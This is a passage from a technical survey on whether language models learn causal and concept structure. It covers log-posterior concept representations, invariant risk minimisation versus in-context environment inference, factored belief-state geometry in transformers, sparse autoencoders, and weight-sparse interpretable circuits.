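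$$\big(g(y_k)-g(y_0)\big)^\top f(x)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{20}\big[p(c_j=1\mid y_k)-p(c_j=1\mid y_0)\big]\lambda_j(x)+\text{constant}.$$

So 20 log-odds are enough, and they fit easily in 4,096 dimensions. If pairs of concepts also interact, the 190 possible pairs bring the total to 210 numbers, which still fit easily.

However, independence given the context is an extra assumption. Liu and colleagues try to derive it by arguing that if the context almost settles all the concepts, the joint posterior is close to a product of separate posteriors. The two are close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that measure gives little weight to rare configurations, and the formula uses the logarithms of their probabilities. Suppose a passage is about a high, cold village with probability 0.99 and a low, mild one with probability 0.01. Treating altitude and temperature as independent gives the low, mild village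 a probability of 0.0001. The divergence is only about 0.06, but the log posterior of that configuration is −9.2 instead of −4.6.

### Simulations and tests on language models

In the simulations, Liu and colleagues generated binary concepts from random causal graphs, then produced observed binary variables from those concepts. They trained a small network to predict one observed variable from the others and tested whether a linear classifier could read the concepts from the network's activations. With three concepts in a chain, the classifier's accuracy rose as they added observed variables. A larger set of observed variables determines the concepts more precisely. With four to eight concepts, the results were similar across graphs of different density.

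This is what the theory predicts, but the simulations were small. Eight binary concepts have 256 configurations, and each layer of the network had 256 units, so the configurations never outnumbered the dimensions, whereas in a language model they would.

For real language models, nobody has a list of the true concepts, so Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem. They used 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one respect, such as "accept" and "accepted", "actor" and "actress", or "April" and "avril". For each set, they computed two directions in the model's last layer:

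- the average difference between the vectors of the paired words, and
- the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell the two groups of words apart.

They then took the inner product of every difference with every classifier. The theory predicts a value near 1 when both belong to the same concept and lower values otherwise, so the 27-by-27 table should resemble an identity matrix. It did in the Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

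The original test used the same word pairs to determine both directions, which could have inflated the match. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated it on Pythia and Llama-2 models, using half of each set of pairs to compute the differences and the other half to train the classifiers. The pattern remained, and a comparison with randomly shuffled labels indicated that it was not due to chance. It also appeared in eight new sets, with pairs such as "good" and "bad" or "authentic" and "fake".

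These experiments test linear encoding well but test the theorem only weakly. Any representation in which changing a concept adds roughly the same vector would pass, whether or not that vector is related to posterior probabilities. Most of the pairs also show the concept in the words themselves, so a model doesn't have to infer from context that "accepted" is in the past tense. A closer test would use passages that gradually vary the probability of a hidden concept, and check whether the vector changes in proportion to the log-odds.

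### Choosing a basis by sparsity

If the context vector does mix log posteriors, the next problem is to separate them. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from the version with one set of log posteriors per concept:

$$f(x)\approx A\,u(x)+b,$$

where $u(x)$ lists the log posteriors of the values of each concept. Twenty binary concepts need only 40 entries. But both $A$ and $u$ are unknown. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $u$ by $Ru$ and $A$ by $AR^{-1}$ gives the same context vectors, so the freedom from the two-dimensional example is back. It gets worse if there are more entries than dimensions.

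To choose among these solutions, Liu and colleagues assume that only a few concepts are active in any one context. The usual tool for finding concepts in activations, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations from a small number of features and treats a feature near zero as inactive. This would be wrong for log posteriors, because a concept with probability 1 has a log posterior of 0, while one with probability 0.001 has −6.9. Pushing the entries towards zero would therefore push every concept towards certainty. Liu and colleagues exponentiate the entries first, so that the sparsity penalty applies to the probabilities.

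They built 12 variants and compared them with sparse autoencoders on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, using the word-pair probes and 113 other datasets. They report that their method did better. This is evidence that the method finds useful features, but the probes cover only concepts that people had already thought of.

A sparsity penalty recovers the right concepts only if those concepts are sparse. If passages about high villages are nearly always about cold ones, a single feature for "high and cold" has one active entry where separate features for altitude and temperature have two, so the penalty would favour the merged feature. Lachapelle's method avoids some of this problem by penalising links between variables over time, but it needs sequences with varied influences on those variables.

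### The graph among the concepts

Even if the unmixing worked perfectly and gave the exact posterior of every configuration in every context, it would not show which concepts cause which. Averaging the posteriors over contexts would give $p(c)$, which shows how often concepts occur together. In the model of text, the graph among the concepts affects the data only through $p(c)$. As with the village records, an arrow between altitude and temperature can fit $p(c)$ in either direction. Both graphs then give the same context vectors, so the direction can't be recovered from them.

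The theorem does not imply Liu and colleagues' claim, in an earlier version of the paper, that a language model's representation differs from a causal model of its data only by a linear map. As future work, they propose recovering the causal structure from the unmixed concepts. This might work, but it would require the same kinds of assumptions that causal discovery needs for measured variables. Also, $p(c)$ describes concepts in text, and writers do not mention things in proportion to how often they occur. Liu and colleagues make the related argument that language models imitate people's model of the world and not the world itself.

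### From the optimum to a trained network

All of these theorems describe models that match the true distribution exactly. Marconato and colleagues give reasons why real models don't. A model with a fixed number of dimensions can represent only some distributions. The softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can't assign zero probability to sequences that never occur in real text. And training may stop before it reaches the best solution.

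A predictor that is only close to optimal may not determine the hidden variables. Suppose token vectors differ by only 0.001 along one direction. Moving a context vector by 10 units in that direction then changes a token's log-odds by only 0.01. For a choice between two equally likely tokens, this raises the loss by about 0.00001. Two models could therefore have almost the same loss even if one stores a concept along that direction and the other stores noise there.

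The predicted distribution is better determined than the hidden variables. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) studies models that fill in hidden tokens, and considers data that are part code and part prose. If enough of the surrounding text is always visible, it shows whether a document is code or prose, and the model can be badly wrong about the overall proportions with almost no increase in loss. A next-token model has to start each document without any context, so the same error does increase its loss. If half the documents are code and the model expects 90%, the extra loss is about 0.51 nats per document. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, that is only 0.0005 nats per token, which is easy to overlook.

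The theorems also cover only the last layer. Liu and colleagues note that concepts often appear in linear form in the middle layers, but that this form sometimes weakens or changes towards the output. The theorems therefore don't apply to Butkus and Kriegeskorte's successful edit, which was in layer 3 of 12.

In one respect, trained models are more regular than the theory requires. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers regularly see parallel differences when they plot the main directions of variation in a model's vectors. Large distortions in directions that don't affect predictions would hide this pattern, so they are probably small in practice. Perhaps the diversity condition holds for the dimensions that developers choose, leaving no unused directions. Or perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm tends to produce more regular representations among those that predict equally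 well.

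## Does varied training data separate stable relations from incidental ones?

The theorems about optimal predictors treat the training data as a single distribution, but training text comes from encyclopedias, forums, novels and news sites. Some regularities hold in all of these sources, while others hold in only a few. Since a mechanism should keep working when other parts of the system change, varied data might help a model distinguish mechanisms from regularities specific to certain sources.

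### Invariance as a mark of mechanism

In an SCM, the distribution of a variable given its direct causes stays the same when any of the other equations change, but its distribution given anything else may change. This is why *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) counts the direct causes of a label as its invariant features.

In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned the idea into a method called invariant causal prediction. It takes a target variable and data from several environments. For every subset of the other variables, it tests whether the target's distribution given that subset is the same in all environments. It then reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

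Suppose the target is fuel use in the mountain villages, Swiss villages lie higher than Austrian ones, and Switzerland subsidises ski lifts. The number of lifts fails the test, because villages with the same number of lifts use different amounts of fuel in the two countries. Temperature passes, but so does altitude, because altitude affects temperature in the same way in both countries. The subsets {temperature} and {altitude} have no variable in common, so the method reports no causes. If the data also include a third region beside a warm sea, where villages are warmer than those at the same altitude in the other two, altitude fails. Every subset that passes then contains temperature, and the method correctly reports it as the cause.

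The environments therefore have to differ in the right equations, but not in the fuel equation itself. Hidden common causes can also mislead the test. In the hidden-coin system, $X$ and $Y$ show the same face however biased the hidden coin is. Their relation would look perfectly invariant across data from a hundred differently biased coins, although $X$ has no effect on $Y$.

### Invariant risk minimisation

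Testing subsets requires a list of variables, which images and text don't come with. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to learn the features as well. They split a network into a representation $\phi$, which computes features, and a classifier $w$, which predicts from them. If $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

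So a single classifier has to be the best possible one in every environment at once.

Suppose a model has to predict a yes-or-no label from two cues whose errors are independent. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each cue agrees with the label.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Both pooled | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cue | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Incidental cue | 95 | 75 | 85 | 10 |

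Ordinary training on the pooled data produces a model that uses both cues but gives the incidental one more weight. When the cues disagree, the incidental cue is right 59% of the time, so the model's best guess always follows it. The model is then right 85% of the time on the pooled data and 10% of the time in the new environment, where the stable cue is still right 80% of the time. Its average loss there is about 1.22, compared with 0.69 for giving each outcome a probability of one half.

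IRM rejects the incidental cue because the right confidence in it is 0.95 in A and 0.75 in B, and no single classifier can give both. The right confidence in the stable cue is 0.8 everywhere. (The loss has to score probabilities for this to work. "Follow the incidental cue" is the best yes-or-no rule for that cue in both environments, so counting errors would not reveal the difference.)

The objective is hard to use in practice. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) explains that each constraint contains its own optimisation problem, so practical methods replace the constraints with a penalty. It is still unclear how best to choose the penalty's weight, which can change which model scores better. In the two-cue example, a model that uses both cues has an average loss of 0.321 with one shared classifier and 0.287 with a separate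 classifier for each environment. One natural penalty is the gap between these losses, 0.034. A model that uses only the stable cue has no gap but a loss of 0.500, so using both cues still scores better overall unless the weight is above about 5.4.

IRM also does worse in large networks, which Lin and colleagues attribute mainly to overfitting. A network that has memorised its training examples has almost no loss in any environment, so it meets IRM's constraints whichever cue it uses. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) states that no method designed for unfamiliar environments convincingly beats plain pooled training on the standard benchmarks.

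### Pooled data without labels

IRM needs to know which environment each example came from, and Lin and colleagues prove that this information is essential. In a second world, the previously incidental cue could be right 85% of the time everywhere, while the other is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The pooled data from the two worlds would look identical, even though the worlds have different stable cues. Their theorem shows that, whatever process produced the pooled data, another process with different invariant features fits the data equally well. A learner needs further information or an assumption to choose between the two processes.

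They demonstrated the problem with pictures of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green. In one dataset, the digit's shape was the stable cue and its colour the incidental one; the other dataset reversed these roles. The table gives accuracy in a test environment where the incidental cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Stable cue only | 72.1% | 85.0% |
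| Ordinary pooled training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |

EIIL first trains an ordinary model and uses it to guess how to group the examples, assuming that this model relies on the incidental cue. In the second dataset, colour was both the stable cue and the stronger one, so the ordinary model relied on it and EIIL's assumption was wrong.

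As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose using extra information about each example, such as its date or location, to divide the data. Their method looks for a division that makes the incidental relations vary as much as possible between parts, then keeps the features that predict equally well in every part.

### Does web text identify its sources?

Web text often comes with this kind of information. A page has an address and usually a date, and its style may reveal where it came from. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a classifier for toxic comments. Bad grammar might be correlated with toxicity on Reddit but not in *New York Times* comments. Comparing the two would show that grammar is an unreliable sign of toxicity.

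Unlabeled documents also carry information about their source, because all the sentences in a document usually come from the same place. The impossibility theorem applies to pooled single examples. Suppose instead that each document contains two examples from the same environment. In the original two-cue world, the incidental cue is right both times in 73.25% of documents, compared with 72.25% if it were right 85% of the time in every environment. Pairs of examples therefore reveal which cue varies, and longer documents make the difference easier to detect. A next-token model trains on whole documents and could in principle use this difference.

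Even when the source of each text is known, the sources may not differ in a useful way. Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, point out that when nobody knows the causal model, the choice of environments defines which correlations count as spurious. In their example, language models give "he" a much higher score than "she" in a sentence about the best doctor. An invariance method can drop this association only if at least one environment lacks it. Otherwise, the association looks as stable as grammar. The method can also drop relations that are real but vary between sources. "Football" means different sports in British and American newspapers, and a model that kept only what the two have in common would lose which sport the word refers to in each.

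### Next-token training rewards recognising the source

A model can infer which source a text comes from and use the relations that hold in that source, so it doesn't have to discard relations that vary between sources. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that minimising the ordinary training loss leads to this behaviour.

In their framework, each training sequence comes from one of $N$ sources, and source $c$ has its own distribution $Q^{(c)}$. The best next-token prediction is then a weighted average of what the sources would predict:

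$$Q(x_{\ell+1}\mid x_{1:\ell})=\sum_{c=1}^{N}Q(c\mid x_{1:\ell})\;Q^{(c)}(x_{\ell+1}\mid x_{1:\ell}).$$

The weight $Q(c\mid x_{1:\ell})$ is the probability that a document comes from source $c$, given the text so far. At the start of the document, each weight is that source's share of the training data. As the text goes on, the weights usually concentrate on one source, and the predictions improve. Adapting to the context this way, without changing the network's parameters, is a form of in-context learning.

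For the two cues, this gives the opposite result from IRM. A model that has recognised environment A should follow the incidental cue, which is right 95% of the time there. In B it should follow the stable cue. Its average accuracy then rises from 85% to 87.5%, and its loss falls from 0.321 to 0.287. The IRM penalty targets this same gap of 0.034. IRM closes the gap by giving up the incidental cue, which raises the loss to 0.500, whereas next-token training closes it by identifying the environment. The model may be able to identify the environment without labels, because the two cues agree 77% of the time in A and 65% in B.

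Riechers and colleagues tested their framework by training small transformers on artificial sequences. In one experiment, each sequence was filler words with an occasional "Mr." followed by a name. The name was always Wonka in half the sequences and always Dursley in the other half. The trained model was unsure of the first name in a sequence but confident about the later ones. It learned this with a fairly sudden drop in loss, which researchers associate with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A recurrent network, which has no attention heads, showed the same change, so the data seem to matter more here than the architecture.

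In another experiment, each sequence was a series of flips of one coin, drawn from a bag of $N$ coins with evenly spaced biases. The transformers' loss at each position closely matched the theoretical prediction. For example, suppose the bag holds three coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, and a trained model is given flips of the fair one. Before the first flip, it gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct. After one head, it raises the probability to 0.583, because the coin is now more likely to be the one that favours heads, and its expected loss rises from 0.693 to 0.707. The loss falls again after enough flips. A model's loss on one source therefore depends on which other sources it trained on. With very many coins, the average extra loss after $\ell$ flips is about $1/(2\ell)$, so it halves whenever the context doubles.

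The framework covers only sources that were in the training data. What the same kind of model would do in the new environment, where the incidental cue is right 10% of the time, depends on its training environments:

- If it trained only on A and B, it would settle on B, which fits the new data less badly. In B it follows the stable cue, so it would be right 80% of the time.
- If the incidental cue had been right 85% of the time in B instead of 75%, the model would follow that cue there too and be right 10% of the time.
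- If it had trained on many environments, with the cue's reliability ranging from 0% to 100%, it could estimate the reliability from labelled examples in the context. It would then predict the opposite of what the incidental cue indicates and be right 90% of the time, which is better than the stable cue alone.

Variety helps in the last case, but the model learns from it how to measure a relation and never has to mark that relation as incidental.

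Gupta and colleagues build a training method on this idea. Their model predicts each label from the current input and earlier inputs from the same environment, without the earlier labels. They prove that the method behaves like ordinary pooled training when there is no context, and that it can match the best predictor for the environment when the context is long enough. Their result for new environments assumes that each label's inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution and, roughly, that the new environment resembles a training environment more than it resembles any training environment with the two labels swapped. Without the second condition, unlabelled inputs could reveal the two groups but not which label belongs to which group.

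### Can ordinary training discard the varying part?

Even without a penalty, the training algorithm might favour stable relations. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, prove that it does in a simple setting, where a model learns a matrix from linear measurements. The true signal has a stable part, which is the same in every environment, and a spurious part, whose strength varies but does not average to zero. Gradient descent recovers only the stable part if each training batch comes from a single environment and the steps are large, but it learns both parts if each batch mixes the environments.

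Early in training, each step multiplies the spurious part of the model by roughly $1+\eta s$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $s$ is the spurious part's strength in that batch. Suppose $s$ is 9 in one environment and −7 in another, so that it averages 1, and $\eta$ is 0.05. With mixed batches, the spurious part grows by 5% per step. If batches alternate between the two environments, it grows by 45% and then shrinks by 35%, which leaves $1.45\times0.65\approx0.94$ of its original size. Over repeated pairs of steps it shrinks toward zero, while the stable part, whose strength is 1 in both environments, keeps growing by 5% per step. This happens only if the steps are large enough. With $\eta=0.01$, the two factors are 1.09 and 0.93, so the spurious part grows by about 1% over each pair of steps.

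Xu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why special invariance methods may be unnecessary in practice. It seems unlikely to explain much about language models, though, because developers normally mix many sources in each batch, and in that case the model learns the spurious part as well. The effect also requires the spurious relation to change sign between environments. If $s$ is positive everywhere, every factor is above 1, and the spurious part grows however the batches are arranged. The incidental cue in the two-cue example is helpful in both A and B, so this effect would not remove it. Also, unlike a transformer, the model in the proof cannot recognise the environment from its context.

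### An early attempt with language models

Peyrard and colleagues extended IRM to language models in 2021. They used models that fill in hidden words, and gave each environment its own output layer on top of a shared network. The model averaged the outputs of all these layers to make each prediction, but training alternated between environments, updating only the shared network and the current environment's layer. In theory, this competition between environments settles on features that work equally well in all of them.

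In their first test, one environment was clean Wikipedia articles and the other was full Wikipedia pages with the HTML left in. They continued training two existing models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and then measured perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 14.43 | 6.71 |
| Ordinary training | 4.71 | 3.93 |
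| Averaged output layers, no taking turns | 4.66 | 3.79 |
| Invariant training | 4.43 | 3.66 |

Invariant training did best, but most of the improvement came from the further training itself. HTML is also easy to recognise, so a larger model might have learned to predict both kinds of text without confusing them.

Their second test concerned gender bias. They swapped the gendered words in part of a text collection and treated the swapped and unswapped parts as two environments. Invariant training reduced the bias more than ordinary training did, but the difference disappeared once the smaller part was more than about 80% the size of the larger. This makes sense because a correlation that points one way in half the data and the other way in the rest cancels out in the pooled data. For a single known bias, balancing the data can therefore work as well as an invariance method.

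### Forecasting when the graph changes

Wang and colleagues tested how varied training data affects the graphs they extract from forecasters. They divided a simulated time series of ten variables into 2, 5 or 10 successive regimes and gave each its own random causal graph. They trained one transformer on the whole series. The table gives F1 scores for the linear systems. With a single graph throughout, the transformer scored 0.95.

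| Graphs in the series | Transformer, 50,000 steps | Transformer, 100,000 steps | Transformer, 1 million steps | VAR-LiNGAM, 1 million steps | One fixed graph, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

According to the abstract, causal accuracy improves with the volume and heterogeneity of the data. More data helped in every row, but more graphs always made the scores worse. The nonlinear systems show the same pattern, with scores falling from 0.59 to 0.47 to 0.30 at a million steps as the number of graphs grows. At most, heterogeneity increases the transformer's lead over some classical methods.

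Part of that lead arises because VAR-LiNGAM returns one graph for the whole series, which cannot be right for every regime. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the best score a single graph could get, assuming that the true links fall at random among the 500 candidates and that the graph contains the 30 links that occur in the most regimes. VAR-LiNGAM's scores are all close to this estimate. With two or five graphs and a million steps, the transformer scores clearly above it, so its sensitivity to past values must change from one regime to another, as the context-inference account predicts. With ten graphs, the transformer scores close to the estimate, and there is little sign that it separates the regimes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a flexible model may rely on spurious correlations when it has too little data for the number of structures it has to learn.

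Random graphs have almost nothing in common, so these tests show whether a model can keep several structures apart but reveal little about whether variety helps it find a shared one. In a more relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues rewired only a small part of the graph between regimes, which is the kind of change expected in the real world under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The transformer then needed much less data to reach a given accuracy, although nothing in its design favoured small changes. It could presumably reuse what it had learned about the links that stayed the same.

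Giving the transformer a label for the current regime as an extra input made it more data-efficient on both the simpler and the more complex systems. This suggests that part of the difficulty is recognising the regime, not only learning its links.

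## Are the representations and circuits of trained models sparse and modular?

The graphs that Wang and colleagues extracted describe how a forecaster's output depends on its inputs. They don't show how the network computes that output, or whether it has a separate part for each mechanism. It is tempting to expect a sparse world to produce a sparse network, but "sparse" can mean three things here:

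- A causal graph is sparse if each variable has few direct causes.
- Activations are sparse if few neurons are active on any one input.
- Weights are sparse if most of them are zero, so that each neuron connects to few others.

Each of these can occur without the others. In the village example, temperature has a single observed cause, altitude. But if the relation is curved, a network may need many neurons to approximate it, and minimizing the training loss doesn't require any weight to be zero. Conversely, a network that isn't given the altitude column could be very sparse, using a single weight to predict temperature from the number of ski lifts, even though lifts do not affect temperature.

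*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post on an online forum, adds the notion of circuit sparsity, which concerns how many of a network's features interact. Weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if one treats the individual neurons and channels as the features, but neither implies anything about the world's causal graph.

### Belief vectors

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked whether a network represents the parts of a hidden process separately. They used processes that emit a token at each step and then move to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend on the current state. Someone who sees only the tokens can rarely be sure of the state. But everything in the past that helps to predict the future fits into one vector $\eta$, which gives the probability of each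 hidden state. This is the belief vector, and each new token $x$ updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

For every pair of states, the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from the first state to the second. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

When a process has three hidden states, every belief vector is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. In 2024, Shai and colleagues found that a linear map from the activations of transformers trained on such processes recovered each context's position in this triangle. Researchers call the arrangement of these points belief-state geometry.

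Suppose the hidden state has parts, such as whether a village is high or low and whether it is winter or summer. A joint representation of beliefs about them stores a probability for each of the four combinations, which takes three numbers because the four add up to one. A factored representation stores only the probability of "high" and the probability of "winter". If these are 0.9 and 0.6 and the two parts are independent, the combinations have probabilities 0.54, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04, so the two numbers determine all four. The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. For $N$ parts with three states each, the joint form needs $3^N-1$ dimensions and the factored form needs $2N$.

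The factored form loses nothing as long as new tokens keep the beliefs about the parts independent. This happens when the matrix for every token is a product of one matrix per part:

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)}\otimes\cdots\otimes T_N^{(x)}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector or matrix by every entry of the other. If the belief vector is also a product, then

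$$(\eta_1\otimes\cdots\otimes\eta_N)\,T^{(x)} = (\eta_1T_1^{(x)})\otimes\cdots\otimes(\eta_NT_N^{(x)}),$$

so a model can update each part on its own. Shai and colleagues call such parts conditionally independent.

Many words break this condition. Suppose the four combinations of high or low village and winter or summer start out equally likely, and a diary is equally likely to mention snow in all of them except a low village in summer, where it never does. After the word "snow", the three remaining combinations have probability 1/3 each, so "high" and "winter" each have probability 2/3. A model that stored only those two numbers would have to treat altitude and season as independent, and would give a low village in summer a probability of $1/3\times1/3=1/9$ instead of zero.

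### Five hidden factors behind 433 tokens

Shai and colleagues ran five small processes in parallel. At each step, three of the processes emit one of three symbols and the other two emit one of four. Every combination of symbols has its own token, which gives $3^3\times4^2=432$ tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The transformer receives only the token numbers, with no indication that a token such as 347 stands for five separate symbols.

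Beliefs about each of the five processes vary in two dimensions. (Two of the processes have no finite set of ordinary hidden states, but a vector of three numbers still summarises the past of each.) The joint representation therefore varies in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions and the factored one in $5\times2=10$.

In the first experiment, the five processes were independent. After training, a linear map from the activations accurately recovered the beliefs about each process. This would be possible with either a joint or a factored representation, so Shai and colleagues also counted how many dimensions contain 95% of the variation in the activations. The theory predicts 135 dimensions for the joint representation and 10 for the factored one. The count was about 100 in an untrained network and 11 in the trained network.

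They then varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, to find the directions that belong to that process. The five sets of directions needed 14 dimensions when counted separately, and all the data together needed 12, so the sets barely overlapped. This factoring was already present in the embeddings, the vectors the network looks up for each token before any other computation.

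The main network's activations had only 120 dimensions, too few to represent the joint form in full. But networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation.

The form of the output layer partly explains this, though. When the processes are independent, the log-probability of a token is a sum of five terms, one for each hidden symbol, so the log-odds of all 432 tokens vary in at most $3\times2+2\times3=12$ dimensions. As with the identifiability results for the last layer, directions beyond these can't affect the next-token prediction. A network that kept all 242 dimensions up to the last layer would store most of them for no benefit.

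In the second experiment, the processes formed a chain, and symbols from earlier processes changed how later ones behaved. The processes were no longer independent, but were still conditionally independent given the tokens, because each token reveals every symbol. The activations again came to occupy about 10 dimensions. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment provided, because the log-probability of a token is no longer a sum of five separate terms.

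It also shows that counting dimensions can reveal the separate processes but not how they influence one another, because the activations have the same number of dimensions whether or not they do. Any influence would have to be found in how the network updates its beliefs or in the finer arrangement of the activations.

The third experiment made exact factoring impossible by replacing the true token with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. A token that is unlikely under one process is more likely to be a replacement, so it is also weaker evidence about the other four. Beliefs about the processes therefore become correlated, and a model that stores them separately predicts less accurately.

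Shai and colleagues tried values of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5. In every case, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed there when $\varepsilon$ was small, but when it was large they slowly spread into more dimensions as the loss fell further. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored representations, even when these make predictions worse.

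The early collapse shows that training reaches a factored solution before a more accurate one. It is less clear whether training favours factored solutions in themselves. Gradient descent might just learn the most useful directions first, and here those are probably the ones that represent separate beliefs about the five processes. Either way, the factored solution is temporary when a different solution has lower loss. Older recurrent networks also tended to factor their representations, though less cleanly at larger sizes, so factoring does not require attention.

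All of these processes are synthetic, and they suit factoring unusually well. In the first two experiments, every token carries separate information about each hidden part, whereas a word like "snow" is evidence about several things at once. The beliefs about each process also correspond one-to-one with the probabilities of its next symbol, so the experiments can't distinguish a network that tracks hidden states from one that only encodes its next-symbol predictions.

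Tests on more realistic text are at an early stage. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text whose style depended on a hidden variable with eight values. A linear map from the activations explained about half of the variation in the correct beliefs ($R^2=0.49$). It identified the current value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the best possible observer. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives in a model of naturalistic text. Both prediction and intervention supported reading the shape as a set of beliefs in only one group of features.

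### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

For example, two neurons can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the activations along its direction gives 1 and measuring along the other two gives −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the negative values, so the network recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are active together, each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active at the same time. Under this hypothesis, the features are sparse even though each neuron responds to several of them.

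The sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition by offering many more features than there are neurons. Researchers have found many features this way that seem to match recognisable concepts. But in Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the comparison was with autoencoders whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values:

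| Test | Trained autoencoders | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Since the baselines do almost as well, good scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained and sometimes split one concept into several features.

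The factored representations are another reason for caution. In the plane for one process, nearly every context has a nonzero position, and nearby positions represent similar beliefs. Shai and colleagues point out that this contradicts the assumption that a network with enough dimensions would make all concepts perpendicular. An autoencoder could assign a separate feature to each of many regions in such a plane, making a continuous belief look like a collection of on-off concepts.

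### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks that were sparse from the start, rather than searching an ordinary network for a sparse description.

Their models are transformers trained to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The permitted number of nonzero weights starts at all of them and shrinks during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The procedure also makes activations mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero. (SPARTAN, by contrast, penalises links between objects in a scene, which a network may compute with as many weights as it likes.)

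To measure how well separated the computations were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target. They removed (ablated) a component by fixing its activation at its average over the training data. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

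Ablations tested whether each circuit was both sufficient and necessary for its task. Ablating everything outside the circuit preserved performance on the task, while ablating only the circuit severely harmed it.

The circuit for closing strings has just 12 components and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which type of closing quote the model predicts.

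Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

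*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but also presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computation. This can happen because the circuit search optimises for components that solve the task while everything else is frozen at its average, and those components might not solve it the same way in the intact network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation test is imperfect and that full confidence would need a stricter one.

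Small circuits appear in models of natural language as well as code. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built with sparse neurons. In one example, a hungry character goes looking for something, and the circuit leads the model to predict "eat". Reversing and amplifying a neuron for hunger sharply lowered the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate". In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour, with a median of 12.

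### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Circuits can be small without this kind of training, which weakens the case that ordinary pretraining leaves mechanisms tangled together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found small sets of neurons in an ordinary dense model, Llama 3.1 8B. For subject–verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", about 200 neurons were almost completely sufficient and necessary for choosing the right verb form. The model has about 459,000 neurons of this type at each token position.

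Two changes in method account for the difference from earlier work. The first made circuits about 100 times smaller by using neuron activations from the transformer's feed-forward layers, whereas earlier comparisons used those layers' outputs. Feed-forward layers sit between attention layers, and each one computes a set of neuron activations, then mixes them into a shorter output vector.

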